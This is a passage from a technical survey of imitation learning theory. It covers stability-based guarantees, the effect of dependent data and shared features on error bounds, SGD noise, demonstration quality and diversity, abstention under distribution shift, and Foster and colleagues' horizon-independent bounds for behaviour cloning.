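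The comparison counts demonstrations, but a demonstration with derivatives contains far more information. The simulated humanoid has 376 state variables and 17 controls, so the expert supplies 6,392 derivatives along with the 17 action values in each state. This is easy when the expert is a neural network, as it was in these experiments. If the derivatives are not available, the method can estimate them by querying the expert in slightly shifted states, and the theorems allow for errors in such estimates. But these states are off the recorded path, and offline imitation was supposed to avoid querying the expert there. A human expert cannot easily report how a hand movement would have changed with each of several hundred variables.

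### Stabilising each demonstration

Human demonstrators also violate the assumption of a single smooth, stable expert policy. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, two runs that start close together can end up far apart, so the experts are not incrementally stable. Block and colleagues therefore moved the stability requirement from the expert to simple controllers built around each recorded run.

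A controller for one step has the form

u = ū + K(s − s̄)

where s̄ and ū are the recorded state and action, and K is a set of correction strengths. In the recorded state it repeats the recorded action, and elsewhere it adds a correction in proportion to the deviation. The learner predicts a short sequence of these controllers at a time. In each step, the current controller reads the actual state, so it can correct small errors before the next prediction. Many robots already work in a similar way, because the policy outputs target positions and a built-in controller moves the arm towards them.

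The learner is a generative model, which draws its controllers from a probability distribution, so it can represent both routes round the obstacle. Its probabilities must not change abruptly between neighbouring states, or a tiny error could put the car in a state where the model behaves quite differently than on the expert's path. Block and colleagues ensure this by adding random noise to the recorded states during training while leaving the controllers unchanged. The same noisy state can then come from either route, so the model learns to choose left or right with probabilities that change gradually. They also add noise to the observed state when the learner drives, so that its inputs resemble those in training.

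Let M be the number of controller sequences in a run. Without the noise, their bound has the form

probability of a gap above ε ≤ M × c(ε) + the sum, over the M predictions, of the model's error on the expert's states

Here c(ε) is the largest change in the model's probabilities between states at most ε apart. The probability refers to any one time in the run, under the most favourable pairing of the learner's and expert's runs. Errors therefore grow at most linearly with the number of predictions. With noise, a similar bound holds without a separate assumption about c(ε), but one version multiplies the model's error by 1/ε², so halving the permitted gap ε quadruples the effect of the same modelling error.

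The bound compares where the expert and the learner are at each moment, rather than their whole runs. If half the experts pass on the left, about half the learner's cars will be on the left at any time. But a single car may switch sides where the routes are close together, even if no expert did.

Only part of the overall guarantee is new:

| Part of the guarantee | Support |
|---|---|
| A small error on the expert's noised states leads to a small execution error | Proved by Block and colleagues |
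| Controllers exist that keep the system close to each recorded run | Assumed in general; proved for smooth dynamics if the controllers stabilise the linear approximation along the run |
| A diffusion model with accurate denoising steps draws accurate samples | Imported from earlier theory |
| The network can represent and learn those denoising steps | Assumed |

In the first version of *Imitating Complex Trajectories*, Block, Pfrommer and Simchowitz (2023) explain that they took the sampling guarantees for diffusion models, which correct random noise in stages, from two earlier analyses and included them for completeness. Any other generative model with a suitable guarantee would also work, because the stability argument handles the distribution shift and needs only a bound on the model's error on expert data.

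Someone still has to provide the controllers. If the dynamics are known, as in a simulator, standard equations from control theory give suitable values of K. Finding these values would be much harder for a robot handling cloth or liquids. In a simulated two-dimensional drone, learning controllers from one demonstration worked better than learning raw actions from ten. In three simulated manipulation tasks, adding noise during both training and execution worked much better than adding it only in training, once the noise was fairly large. Compared with no noise, small amounts slightly improved block-pushing, but most other results were about the same or slightly worse.

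### Separating policy errors from model errors

Like the classical theorems, these results assume a fixed environment, but a policy that is stable on a dry road may be unstable on ice. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with DRIP, a two-layer design. The TaSIL policy chooses an action, and a second controller adjusts it to counter disturbances and errors in the model of the dynamics.

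The second layer, L1-DRAC, needs no training. It predicts the next state from the model, compares the prediction with the measured state, and attributes the difference to a disturbance. It then filters rapid fluctuations out of this estimate and adds an action to counteract the disturbance.

The analysis introduces an imaginary third run, in which the learner drives in a world where the model is exactly right. By the triangle inequality,

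gap between the real learner and the expert ≤ gap caused by the policy + gap caused by the environment

The first part is the gap between the imaginary run and the expert's, and the second is the gap between the imaginary run and the real one. If the policy's errors move the imaginary car 5 centimetres from the expert's path and wind moves the real car another 20 centimetres away from the imaginary one, the total gap is at most 25 centimetres. In TaSIL's theory, the first part shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The second part does not depend on n, so more demonstrations will not reduce the 20 centimetres.

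Combining TaSIL with L1-DRAC leaves some conditions unresolved. L1-DRAC's guarantee requires the system to be stable under the learned policy, but Gahlawat and colleagues assume stability only under the expert's policy. They expect that treating the learner's errors as another disturbance will handle the difference, but they do not prove it. The guarantee also requires the learner's states to stay within a known bound in the imaginary run, which TaSIL does not ensure directly. To meet this condition, they compare the real system with the expert runs in the training set rather than with new ones, so the combined bound does not fully cover generalisation to new starting points.

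The experiment is a small simulation with four state variables, 20 demonstrations and 100 test runs. TaSIL worked well when the model was correct but became unstable under added disturbances, and the second layer restored stability. The simulated system has a separate control for each state variable, so the controller can push directly against any disturbance. A car cannot do this when a gust blows it sideways, because it has to turn first.

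Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, bring the expected disturbances into TaSIL's training. Their loss compares the learner and expert under the worst distribution of states within a chosen distance of the expert's path, and a further term accounts for unsafe regions. Because the expert's actions away from the path are unknown, they estimate those actions from the derivatives of the expert's policy. They demonstrate the method on a simulated drone that must avoid unsafe regions. The chosen distance should be large enough to cover the states the learner will reach, but these depend on the policy that training has yet to produce. They prove that random disturbances add only a finite amount to this distance in a task of fixed length. However, if the learner's policy can amplify small deviations at each step, their bound on that amount grows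 exponentially with the length of the task.

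## 2022–2026: Reducing error on the expert's own states

Stability limits the damage that an error on the expert's states can do. The size of that error depends on the data, the set of policies and the training algorithm.

### What a demonstration is worth

Suppose a policy disagrees with a deterministic expert in 1% of the expert's states. It still has a 0.004% chance of matching the expert on 1,000 independent examples. In a set of a million such policies, about 43 would match by luck. With 2,000 examples, the chance that even one does is below 0.2%. The same reasoning gives the bound for finite sets used earlier. If the set of policies Π contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits N independent examples perfectly has an on-expert error of at most

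ln(|Π|/δ)/N

If no policy fits perfectly, training has to compare average errors, whose random variation generally shrinks only as 1/√N. For infinite policy sets, theorists replace ln |Π| with another measure of complexity. For example, when least squares fits a linear policy to noisy actions, the on-expert error is roughly the noise variance times the number of parameters, divided by N.

Such bounds can greatly overestimate how many examples a neural network needs. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 policies, so ln |Π| is about 22 million and the formula requires over two billion examples to guarantee an error of at most 1%.

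N also assumes that the examples are independent, but the steps of one drive aren't, because neighbouring steps show almost the same piece of road. A common solution is to divide each sequence into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and count the blocks. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces this method to work by Yu in 1994. If the car's situation depends little on what it was five seconds earlier, each block has 50 steps, and fifty one-minute drives count as 600 examples instead of 30,000. For anything that stays the same throughout a drive, such as the weather, there are still only 50 examples, one per drive.

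Counting blocks can waste data, and *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) shows that squared error often allows a better rate. An older method also avoids this waste, but only if the best policy in the set equals the expert's average action given everything that happened before.

For linear least squares, the number of separate runs matters most. *Learning from many trajectories* (2022) considers n runs of H steps with d input variables. Once n is well above d, the error behaves as if all nH examples were independent, provided the runs vary enough. With fewer runs than variables, the worst-case error is at least of order d²/(n²H), which is d/n times the d/(nH) rate for independent examples. Ten runs with 50 variables can therefore have five times the error expected from the total number of steps alone.

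### Sharing what several experts have in common

Cautious and impatient drivers steer differently, but both respond to the car's position, its heading and the bend ahead. A learner that has already found these features in recordings of other drivers has less to learn about a new one. Zhang and colleagues worked out how much this helps in linear systems.

In their model, the state s has d_s variables, the action u has d_a, and

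sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + B·uₜ + random disturbance

There are T source experts and one target expert. They all control the same system, and each keeps it stable. Each expert acts by u = F·Φ·s plus random noise of variance σ². The matrix Φ reduces the state to k features and is the same for everyone, while F differs from expert to expert. The learner first fits Φ and all the source experts' F matrices together, using n₁ demonstrations per source task. It then fixes Φ and fits only the target's F, using n target demonstrations. The on-expert error, here the average squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's action without noise, is at most of order

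σ² × [ k·d_s·log(n₁H·r)/(c·T·n₁·H) + (k·d_a + log(1/δ))/(n·H) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Random variation in the experts' actions | Multiplies both terms |
| k | Number of shared features | Increases both terms |
| d_s | Number of state variables | Increases the first term only |
| d_a | Number of controls | Increases the second term only |
| T, n₁ | Source tasks and demonstrations for each | Reduce the first term |
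| n | Target demonstrations | Reduce the second term |
| H | Steps per demonstration | Reduces both terms |
| c | How well each source expert's states cover the target expert's | Increases the first term when coverage is poor |
| r | Ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the source experts' states | Increases the first term slowly |
| δ | Probability that the bound fails | Increases the second term slowly |

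Suppose a system has 50 state variables, two controls and four features, and the learner has ten demonstrations from each of nine source tasks and five from the target task, each 20 steps long. Without constants, logarithms and c, the two terms are 0.11σ² and 0.08σ². Learning the target's 100 parameters directly from its five demonstrations would give σ². More target demonstrations reduce only the 0.08σ² term.

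Together, the source experts must also use all the target's features. If none of them reacts to the bend ahead, the learner cannot learn from their recordings to look for it.

The factor H in the denominators means that every step of data tightens the bound. This took some work to prove because the noise in an expert's action moves the system, so later states depend on earlier noise. Zhang and colleagues used the theory of self-normalised martingales, which applies because each new noise term averages zero whatever came before. The bound holds only with enough data, and less stable experts require more.

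### Turning the bound into a closed-loop guarantee

So far the bound covers only the target expert's own states. To find out how far the learner strays when it acts by itself, Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the framework from *TaSIL* in three ways.

*TaSIL* assumes a system without random disturbances. Zhang and colleagues compare two runs with the same disturbances, one under the expert and one under the learner. In a linear system, the disturbances cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. If K = FΦ is the expert's full control matrix, the gap between the runs is at most G times the largest difference between the two policies' actions on the learner's states, where

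G = ‖B‖ × Σₜ ‖(A + BK)ᵗ‖

The second change concerns derivatives. The derivative of a linear policy is its control matrix, so the learner has to bring its own matrix K̂ close to K. It can do this from actions alone, because the disturbances push the expert's states in every direction and a wrong entry in K̂ produces wrong actions somewhere in the data. The inequality from *TaSIL* becomes

gap ≤ G × (largest action difference on the expert's states + ‖K̂ − K‖ × gap)

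If ‖K̂ − K‖ is at most 1/(2G), the gap is at most 2G times the largest action difference on the expert's states. With G = 10, as in the earlier lane-keeping example, the learner's correction strength must be within 0.05 of the expert's for this bound to apply. A small enough error on the expert's states guarantees this.

Finally, the inequality involves the largest action difference in a run, while the on-expert error is an average. Because the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest of H values is unlikely to be far above the average, and the conversion adds only a logarithm:

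largest squared gap ≲ G² × log(H/δ) × on-expert error

Unlike the guarantee in *TaSIL*, this one improves with longer demonstrations. With H = 100, reducing the failure probability from 10% to 1% raises the logarithm by only a third.

The theorem works with any bound on the on-expert error small enough to meet the condition on K̂. However, converting the bound into a closed-loop guarantee relies on linearity both to cancel the disturbances and to infer the derivative from the actions.

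Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with four state variables, giving the learner 50 random combinations of them as observations. They ran 100 trials with up to 20 target demonstrations. Learning shared features gave smaller gaps and more stable controllers than learning from the target data alone, especially when target demonstrations were few. It also helped on one of the source tasks. The test favoured the method, because the experts shared features by construction and the learner was given the correct number of features, four.

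### Noise from the training algorithm

The analysis also assumes that the learner finds the best fit to its data. Neural networks usually train by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, so the weights keep fluctuating even late in training. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that these fluctuations can severely degrade a policy's performance without visibly changing its validation loss.

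The experiment made imitation as easy as possible. The expert was a deterministic network controlling a simulated two-legged walker, the learner's policy set contained the expert, and there were 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward from complete runs swung wildly, sometimes between one weight update and the next. These swings persisted even when every training step used fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Changing the network's size or design did not help, nor did standard regularisation. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped but slowed training.

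The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights θ:

average after step t+1 = (1 − γ) × average after step t + γ × θₜ₊₁

The averaged weights are used only for deployment and do not affect training. Block and colleagues tested 278 variations, and wherever they tried averaging, it greatly reduced the swings and never lowered performance.

Their one-parameter model explains why. The correct value of the parameter is μ, and a policy falls off a cliff if its parameter is too far from μ. Suppose the cliff is 0.1 away from μ on either side, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient noise has variance 1. The parameter then settles into random movement around μ with a standard deviation of 0.23, and is over the cliff about two-thirds of the time. An average of the parameter with γ = 0.001 has a standard deviation of 0.022 and is over the cliff less than once in 100,000 times. Measured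 on equally noisy data, the loss is 0.526 for the latest parameter and 0.500 for the average.

Neighbouring policies can therefore have almost the same on-expert error but very different execution errors. In a second example, Block and colleagues proved that execution error near the expert's policy can grow exponentially with the horizon while training loss stays small. The swings in execution error were milder on some other simulated robots. Swings also appeared in a language model trained on children's stories, whose successive versions continued the same story differently.

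### Consistent actions and varied states

Better training cannot make up for demonstrations that contradict one another. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) defines a good dataset as one that leads to little covariate shift. It bounds the shift by a weighted sum of the differences between the learner's and expert's action probabilities on the learner's states. In a task of H steps, the weight falls from H at the first step to 1 at the last, because an early error can affect every later step.

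They therefore recommend that experts act consistently, so that a few examples are enough to learn what the expert does in each state. They also recommend that the data cover varied states, with the variety coming from the environment rather than from erratic actions.

They tested this with scripted experts, adding random noise either to the system or to the expert's actions, with both kinds producing the same spread of states. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, moderate disturbances to the system improved the learner, but very large ones spread the data too thinly. Noise in the expert's actions was only moderately worse than equivalent disturbances to the system when there were 200 demonstrations, and a little of it even helped, but it was much worse when there were only 50. DART's disturbances act like noise in the system, because it records the action the expert intended.

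Human demonstrations of the nut task are harder to interpret:

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Average steps | Variation in actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 200 | 150 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Better | 100 | 190 | 0.062 | 36% |
| Okay | 100 | 250 | 0.099 | 12% |
| Worse | 100 | 350 | 0.061 | 2% |

Success falls as the demonstrations get longer, but the worst group has the least variation in its actions. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their measure, which is taken one step at a time, misses differences in strategy, such as gripping different parts of the nut. The proficient group also provided twice as much data, so the table does not isolate the effect of skill.

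Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, found that differences in speed cause part of the problem. Two operators may move a cup along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. A policy that predicts the next stretch of movement from a camera image then has two different targets for the same image. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict the usual speed in each situation and resampled the recordings to match it, without changing the paths. The average score on four real tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53 out of 1, the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pre-training data.

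### More rooms or more demonstrations

Demonstrations from one kitchen, like steps from one drive, have much in common. They share the same table and lighting, which is a limitation when a robot has to work in many homes. Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot, all with objects or rooms it had not seen in training.

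The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law in the number of training rooms and objects, but not in the number of demonstrations. For pouring from a bottle into a mug, the scores out of 1 in new rooms with new objects were:

| Total demonstrations (approximate) | 2 rooms | 8 rooms | 32 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 900 | – | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Each room had its own bottle and mug. With 230 demonstrations, training on 32 rooms gave worse results than training on eight, probably because each room had only about seven demonstrations. With 900 demonstrations, training on more rooms was clearly better. In a separate test with 16 rooms and 64 sets of objects, going from 800 demonstrations to 6,400 did not improve the score.

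Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 rooms, with a different object in each room. Policies trained this way succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks. Four people collected all the data for two of these tasks in one afternoon. The policies started from a vision network pretrained on other images, and a version without that pretraining scored almost zero. Fifty demonstrations per room may be too few for harder tasks.

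Later work mostly agrees that variety in the training data helps. Shi and colleagues compared three pre-training sets of the same size. Pre-training on a sample from every task gave a score of 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the tasks most similar to the test and 0.33 for a small selection of scenes. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a study that kept the number of training samples fixed and raised the number of locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unseen homes generally improved, and the policy trained on 104 locations came close to one trained in the test homes. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that recording each demonstration from several cameras has an effect similar to adding scenes. Still, *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that controlled studies remain rare.

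### Shift from outside

Failure in a new room differs from both errors in the classical theory because the change of environment causes the shift. The learner may predict the expert perfectly in the training rooms and recover from all its own mistakes there, yet still fail in a room with a glass table. If the new room comes from the same population as the training rooms, the failure is a generalisation error in which each room counts as one example. Training in more rooms from that population may not help if the new environment is of a different kind.

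*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the learner stop when its demonstrations no longer show what to do. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from a training environment, but its recordings of the same expert in the test environment, such as dashcam videos from another city, show the states and not the actions. The learner should rarely stop in the training environment, and it should do about as well as the expert in the test environment until it stops.

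Suppose every training road has both a white line and a kerb. One candidate policy follows the line and another follows the kerb, and both fit the demonstrations perfectly. In a city where the line and the kerb diverge, the two policies disagree, and the data cannot settle which is right. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses such disagreements:

1. It keeps every policy that fits all the training demonstrations and chooses one to drive.
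2. From the others it picks a small group of validators, using the recordings from the test environment.
3. The chosen policy drives until a validator would act differently, and then the car stops.

If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy set, it is among the policies that fit. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the driving policy and the expert produce the same run until they first disagree, so the learner loses nothing if a validator disagrees with the driving policy by then. Using every remaining policy as a validator would ensure this, but the car might stop constantly. Goel and colleagues proved that only about 1/ρ validators are needed to keep the share of late stops in the recorded test runs below ρ on average, however long the task and however large the policy set.

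With n runs from each environment, the stopping rate in training is of order √(ln |Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. The execution error before stopping, as a share of the largest possible cost of a run, is of the same order. If one rule covers all steps, ln |Π| does not grow with the horizon H, so H does not appear in either rate. The constants are large. For a million policies, guaranteeing that both measures are at most 10% with 95% confidence takes about two million runs from each environment.

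Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in which the learner handed control to the expert instead of stopping. They used five simulated tasks, with 30 training demonstrations each, and measured how much of the performance gap between the learner and the expert the handovers closed.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Training runs with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
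| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully was clearly better than choosing them at random only on the pendulum. On the walker, training the validators to disagree with the driving policy on the test recordings mattered more. Ordinary retrained copies closed only 16% of the gap.

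The method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the robot starts work there. It also does not limit how often the learner stops after a large change. When Goel and colleagues tested a walker whose environment differed only by a single shove at the start, the method did not reduce the gap at all, because the later states looked like those in training and the validators did not reject them.

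## 2024: Behaviour cloning without a penalty for task length

In 2024 Foster and colleagues showed that multiplying a bound on the learner's error in states the expert visits by the classical amplification factor can give a final bound that is far too large, even though neither the first bound nor the factor can be improved on its own. If the learner uses the same rule at every step and copies a deterministic expert, the extra factor of H, the task length, disappears.

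### Two tight bounds and their product

Let Π be the set of candidate policies, |Π| its size and R the largest possible total cost of a run. The expert is deterministic and belongs to Π. Without constants, the standard argument has two steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, on-expert error ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.
2. For any policy, execution error ≤ RH × on-expert error.

Together they give an execution error of at most RH × ln(|Π|/δ)/n. If each step can cost up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows with H².

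A bound is tight if the true value comes within a constant factor of it in some problem. Foster and colleagues point out that both steps are tight. The first is tight even with only two candidate policies, and replacing the count of disagreements with a squared, absolute or hinge loss does not help. Longer demonstrations may not help either, because the steps within a run are not independent. Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, which works like the junction with a wrong road, shows that the second step is tight.

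Foster and colleagues at first describe the product as tight for behaviour cloning too, but leave open whether another method could do better with the same demonstrations. They later qualify this by showing that the factor of H disappears if Π is a finite set of deterministic policies and the learner reproduces every recorded action. The factor can remain if the learner fits the data imperfectly, if Π does not contain the expert, or if the policy has a separate rule for every step.

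### Counting runs instead of steps

The result for an exact fit has a short proof, which applies the earlier argument for finite policy sets to whole runs:

1. Let q be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once along one of the expert's runs.
2. A policy with q above some value x fits all n independent demonstrations with probability at most (1 − x)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nx).
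3. The probability that any such policy in Π fits all of them is at most |Π|e^(−nx). This equals δ when x = ln(|Π|/δ)/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits has q ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.
4. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, give the learner and the expert the same chance events. Their costs then differ only if they disagree, and by at most R.

The execution error is therefore at most R × q, which is at most R × ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues state the same bound up to a constant and believe it is new.

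An invented example shows where the standard argument loses a factor of H. A drive has 100 steps, each with a cost of up to 1, so H = R = 100. The policy class Π contains only the expert's policy and a faulty one that goes wrong on 1% of drives. In one version, those drives take place in fog. The expert drives slowly throughout, while the faulty policy picks the normal speed at every step and incurs a cost of 1 each time. In the other, those drives begin at an unusual junction, where the faulty policy takes the wrong road and incurs a cost of 1 at every step until the end. On the right road it would have made no further mistakes. With n = 369 demonstrations and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(|Π|/δ)/n is 1%.

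| | Fog | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on an affected expert run | 100 | 1 |
| On-expert error | 1% | 0.01% |
| Limit on it from the first step | 1% | 1% |
| Execution error | 1 | 1 |
| RH × true on-expert error | 100 | 1 |
| Product of the two bounds | 100 | 100 |
| R × ln(\|Π\|/δ)/n | 1 | 1 |

In the fog case, the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, so multiplying by RH overstates the damage a hundredfold, even though the bound on the on-expert error is exact. In the junction case, each affected run contains a single mistake, so the multiplication is exact and the hundredfold overestimate comes from the bound on the on-expert error.

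In general, if the expert's runs with at least one mistake have m mistakes on average, the on-expert error is mq/H. The first step can be tight only when m is close to H, and the second only when m is close to 1. Foster and colleagues do not use m, but their examples fit this pattern. In the problem they use for their lower bound, the two policies disagree at every step of a rare kind of run. In Ross and Bagnell's problem, a single early mistake causes all the harm.

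The bound is informative only if most runs contain no mistakes. If a learner has an independent 2% chance of error at each of 600 steps, almost every run contains an error, so q is almost 1 and the bound is roughly R. The stability results from control theory are more useful for such a learner because they allow for small errors at every step.

Fitting the demonstrations exactly also matters. Suppose a learner gets 0.01% of the recorded actions wrong in 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps. Those ten mistakes could be wrong turns at the junction in ten different drives. Foster and colleagues show that an average training error of ε per step can cause an execution error of order RHε. Their guarantee for the logarithmic loss grows only by about R times the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. Part of this difference arises because they measure the training error per step but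 the excess logarithmic loss per demonstration. If the logarithmic loss exceeded its minimum by ε at every step, the factor of H would return.

### The logarithmic loss

When a policy gives each action a probability, behaviour cloning usually minimises the *logarithmic loss*, the sum of ln(1/π(a|s)) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a. A recorded action adds 0 to this loss if the policy gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 if 50%, and 4.6 if 1%. Language models train on the same loss, with the text so far as the state and the next word or word fragment as the action.

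Although the loss is a sum over steps, minimising it selects the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they do not affect the choice. This is maximum likelihood estimation, so Foster and colleagues could use existing guarantees for it.

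Those guarantees use the *squared Hellinger distance*, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each possible run:

D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

D² is 0 if the two policies produce each run with the same probability and 2 if they have no runs in common. If the expert always turns left at a junction and the learner does so 99% of the time, D² is about 0.01. If the expert turns left 50% of the time and the learner 51%, D² is only about 0.0001, although the probabilities again differ by one percentage point. The second difference takes far more data to detect than the first.

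The guarantee again has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that minimises the logarithmic loss satisfies

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n

and for any learner and any deterministic expert,

execution error ≤ 4R × D²

Foster and colleagues state the combined bound as 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, which does not contain H. The second part does not depend on how the policy was trained, so researchers can combine it with any other method that has a bound on D².

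Its proof uses a symmetry between the expert and the learner. Suppose one of them controls the run and, at every state visited, we also sample the action the other would have taken. Let ρ be the probability that the two actions differ at least once during the run. The probability of any particular run on which they always agree is the product of the transition probabilities and both policies' probabilities for each action. This product is the same whichever policy is in control, so ρ is too. The execution error is at most Rρ, and for a deterministic expert ρ is at most 4D².

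In the three-step lane example from the performance difference lemma, a learner with a 10% chance per step of steering out of the lane makes an average of 0.3 mistakes along the expert's runs and 0.561 along its own. The probability of at least one mistake is 27.1% in both cases. With R = 3, this gives a bound of 0.813, compared with the classical bound of 0.9 and a true execution error of 0.561.

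Like the classical bound, this one assumes the highest possible cost after the first mistake. Foster and colleagues also prove that D² is the right quantity if the cost is unknown and may depend on the whole history of a run, because for any two policies, some such cost makes the execution error at least R × D²/6.

For a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, keeping the execution error below 1% of R takes this many demonstrations:

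| Steps H | Standard two-step argument | Exact fit, deterministic policies | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,800 | 1,680 | 14,000 |
| 100 | 168,000 | 1,680 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,680,000 | 1,680 | 14,000 |

The logarithmic loss has a larger constant, so the standard formula gives a smaller number for tasks of up to eight steps. The last two columns stay the same because the target is a share of R. Such a target suits a task with a single score at the end, such as whether a robot has picked up a cup. If every step can add 1 to the total, then R = H, and keeping the total error below 1 takes 1,680 exactly fitted demonstrations for 100 steps and 16,800 for 1,000. The number of demonstrations grows linearly with the number of steps, as in the better guarantees for DAgger.

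### One rule for every step

These bounds can still depend on H through |Π|. In a task with 100 states, two actions and 100 steps, a policy that uses the same rule at every step involves 100 choices, one for each state, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ such policies and ln |Π| is 69. A policy with a separate rule for each step involves 10,000 choices, and ln |Π| is 6,931. With 10,000 demonstrations, R = 100 and 95% confidence, the exact-fit bound is 0.72 in the first case and 69 in the second.

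This reconciles the result with the finite-state limits that Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020. Their expert could follow a different rule at every time step, so ln |Π| grew in proportion to H and the bound on execution error grew in proportion to H². The demonstrations then miss different rare situations at different time steps, so the mistakes are spread over many runs, and each mistake can ruin the rest of its run. Both steps of the standard argument can be tight at once if one applies the first separately to the rules for each time step.

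Most practical policies, such as driving networks and language models, use the same weights at every step. For a policy that computes its action probabilities from d features with one set of weights, Foster and colleagues obtain a bound of order Rd/n, up to logarithmic factors. This extends Rajaraman and colleagues' 2021 result for linear rules to other policy sets and to a loss that practitioners already use, whereas the earlier algorithm directly minimised the number of runs containing a disagreement.

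For infinite policy sets, the proof replaces |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate every member closely. Longer tasks need a finer approximation, which adds only a logarithm of H when the policy has a fixed number of parameters but can add a power of H for more flexible sets. Foster and colleagues leave open the best possible dependence on H for those sets.

### What interaction can still add

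When each step has its own rule, asking the expert about the learner's own states can replace R in the bound with the recoverability constant μ. When all steps share one rule, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger is of order μH × ln |Π|/n, which improves on behaviour cloning's only if μ is well below R/H.

They also prove that no interactive method can do better in general. Their lower bound uses a task with two states and two candidate policies. In a version with the car, almost every drive is in clear weather, where both candidates do the same thing. With probability 1/n, a drive is entirely in fog, and the candidates disagree at every step. About 37% of the time, n drives include no foggy one, and the learner has to guess which candidate is the expert. If it guesses wrong half the time, and a wrong guess adds 1 to the error at each step of a foggy drive, its average execution error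 is about 0.18 × H/n.

Asking the expert more questions does not help, because the learner cannot make fog appear. Easy recovery does not help either. μ is 1 here, since an expert who takes over chooses correctly from the next step on. The same limit applies even to a learner that knows the dynamics. In a related task, the limit applies, up to a logarithmic factor, to the number of runs in which the learner consults the expert.

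This comparison counts whole runs, but in the foggy drive one label from the expert is enough, and the other 99 add nothing. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* therefore states its guarantee for STAGGER in terms of the number of labelled states. In tests on four simulated robots with 1,000-step runs, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than behaviour cloning, and on several tasks it did at least as well with half as many. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks.

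The lower bound is also a worst-case result. Foster and colleagues construct tasks in which interaction helps a great deal for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. A learner with only demonstrations must learn the pattern, while DAgger can learn the correction. In another, the expert's action in one state reveals which policy it follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state identifies the expert after a few runs. DAgger gains nothing, because none of its candidate policies would go there either.

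### Experts who act at random

For an expert who makes random choices, the bound has an extra term. With constants and logarithms of n and 1/δ left out, it is

execution error ≤ √(σ² × ln |Π|/n) + R × ln |Π|/n

The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected cost. At each step, the expected cost after the expert's chosen action may differ from the average over all its possible choices. σ² is the square of this difference, averaged over the expert's runs and summed over the steps. It is zero for a deterministic expert, and also for one who passes a tree on the left or right at random if both ways have the same expected cost.

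Suppose instead that the expert tosses a coin to choose between a road that costs nothing and one that costs R = 100. Then σ is 50. After 10,000 demonstrations, the learner's estimate of the coin's probability is typically off by half a percentage point, which changes its expected cost by 0.5. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations only halves this error.

Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the slower rate in general, even with interaction. Since σ² can be as large as R², a task in which each step costs up to 1 may again need a number of demonstrations proportional to H². If no single action raises or lowers the expected future cost by more than a fixed amount, σ² is at most proportional to H, and the number of demonstrations needed is too.

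Rajaraman and colleagues had found a rate of 1/n for random experts in finite-state tasks. Their bound applies to the average over many datasets, whereas Foster and colleagues' lower bound concerns what can happen with a single dataset. In the coin example, the learner takes the expensive road slightly too often with some datasets and slightly too rarely with others, so its execution error averages zero. Foster and colleagues expect that the faster average rate depends on the small number of states and will not extend to general policy sets.

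### Tests with longer tasks

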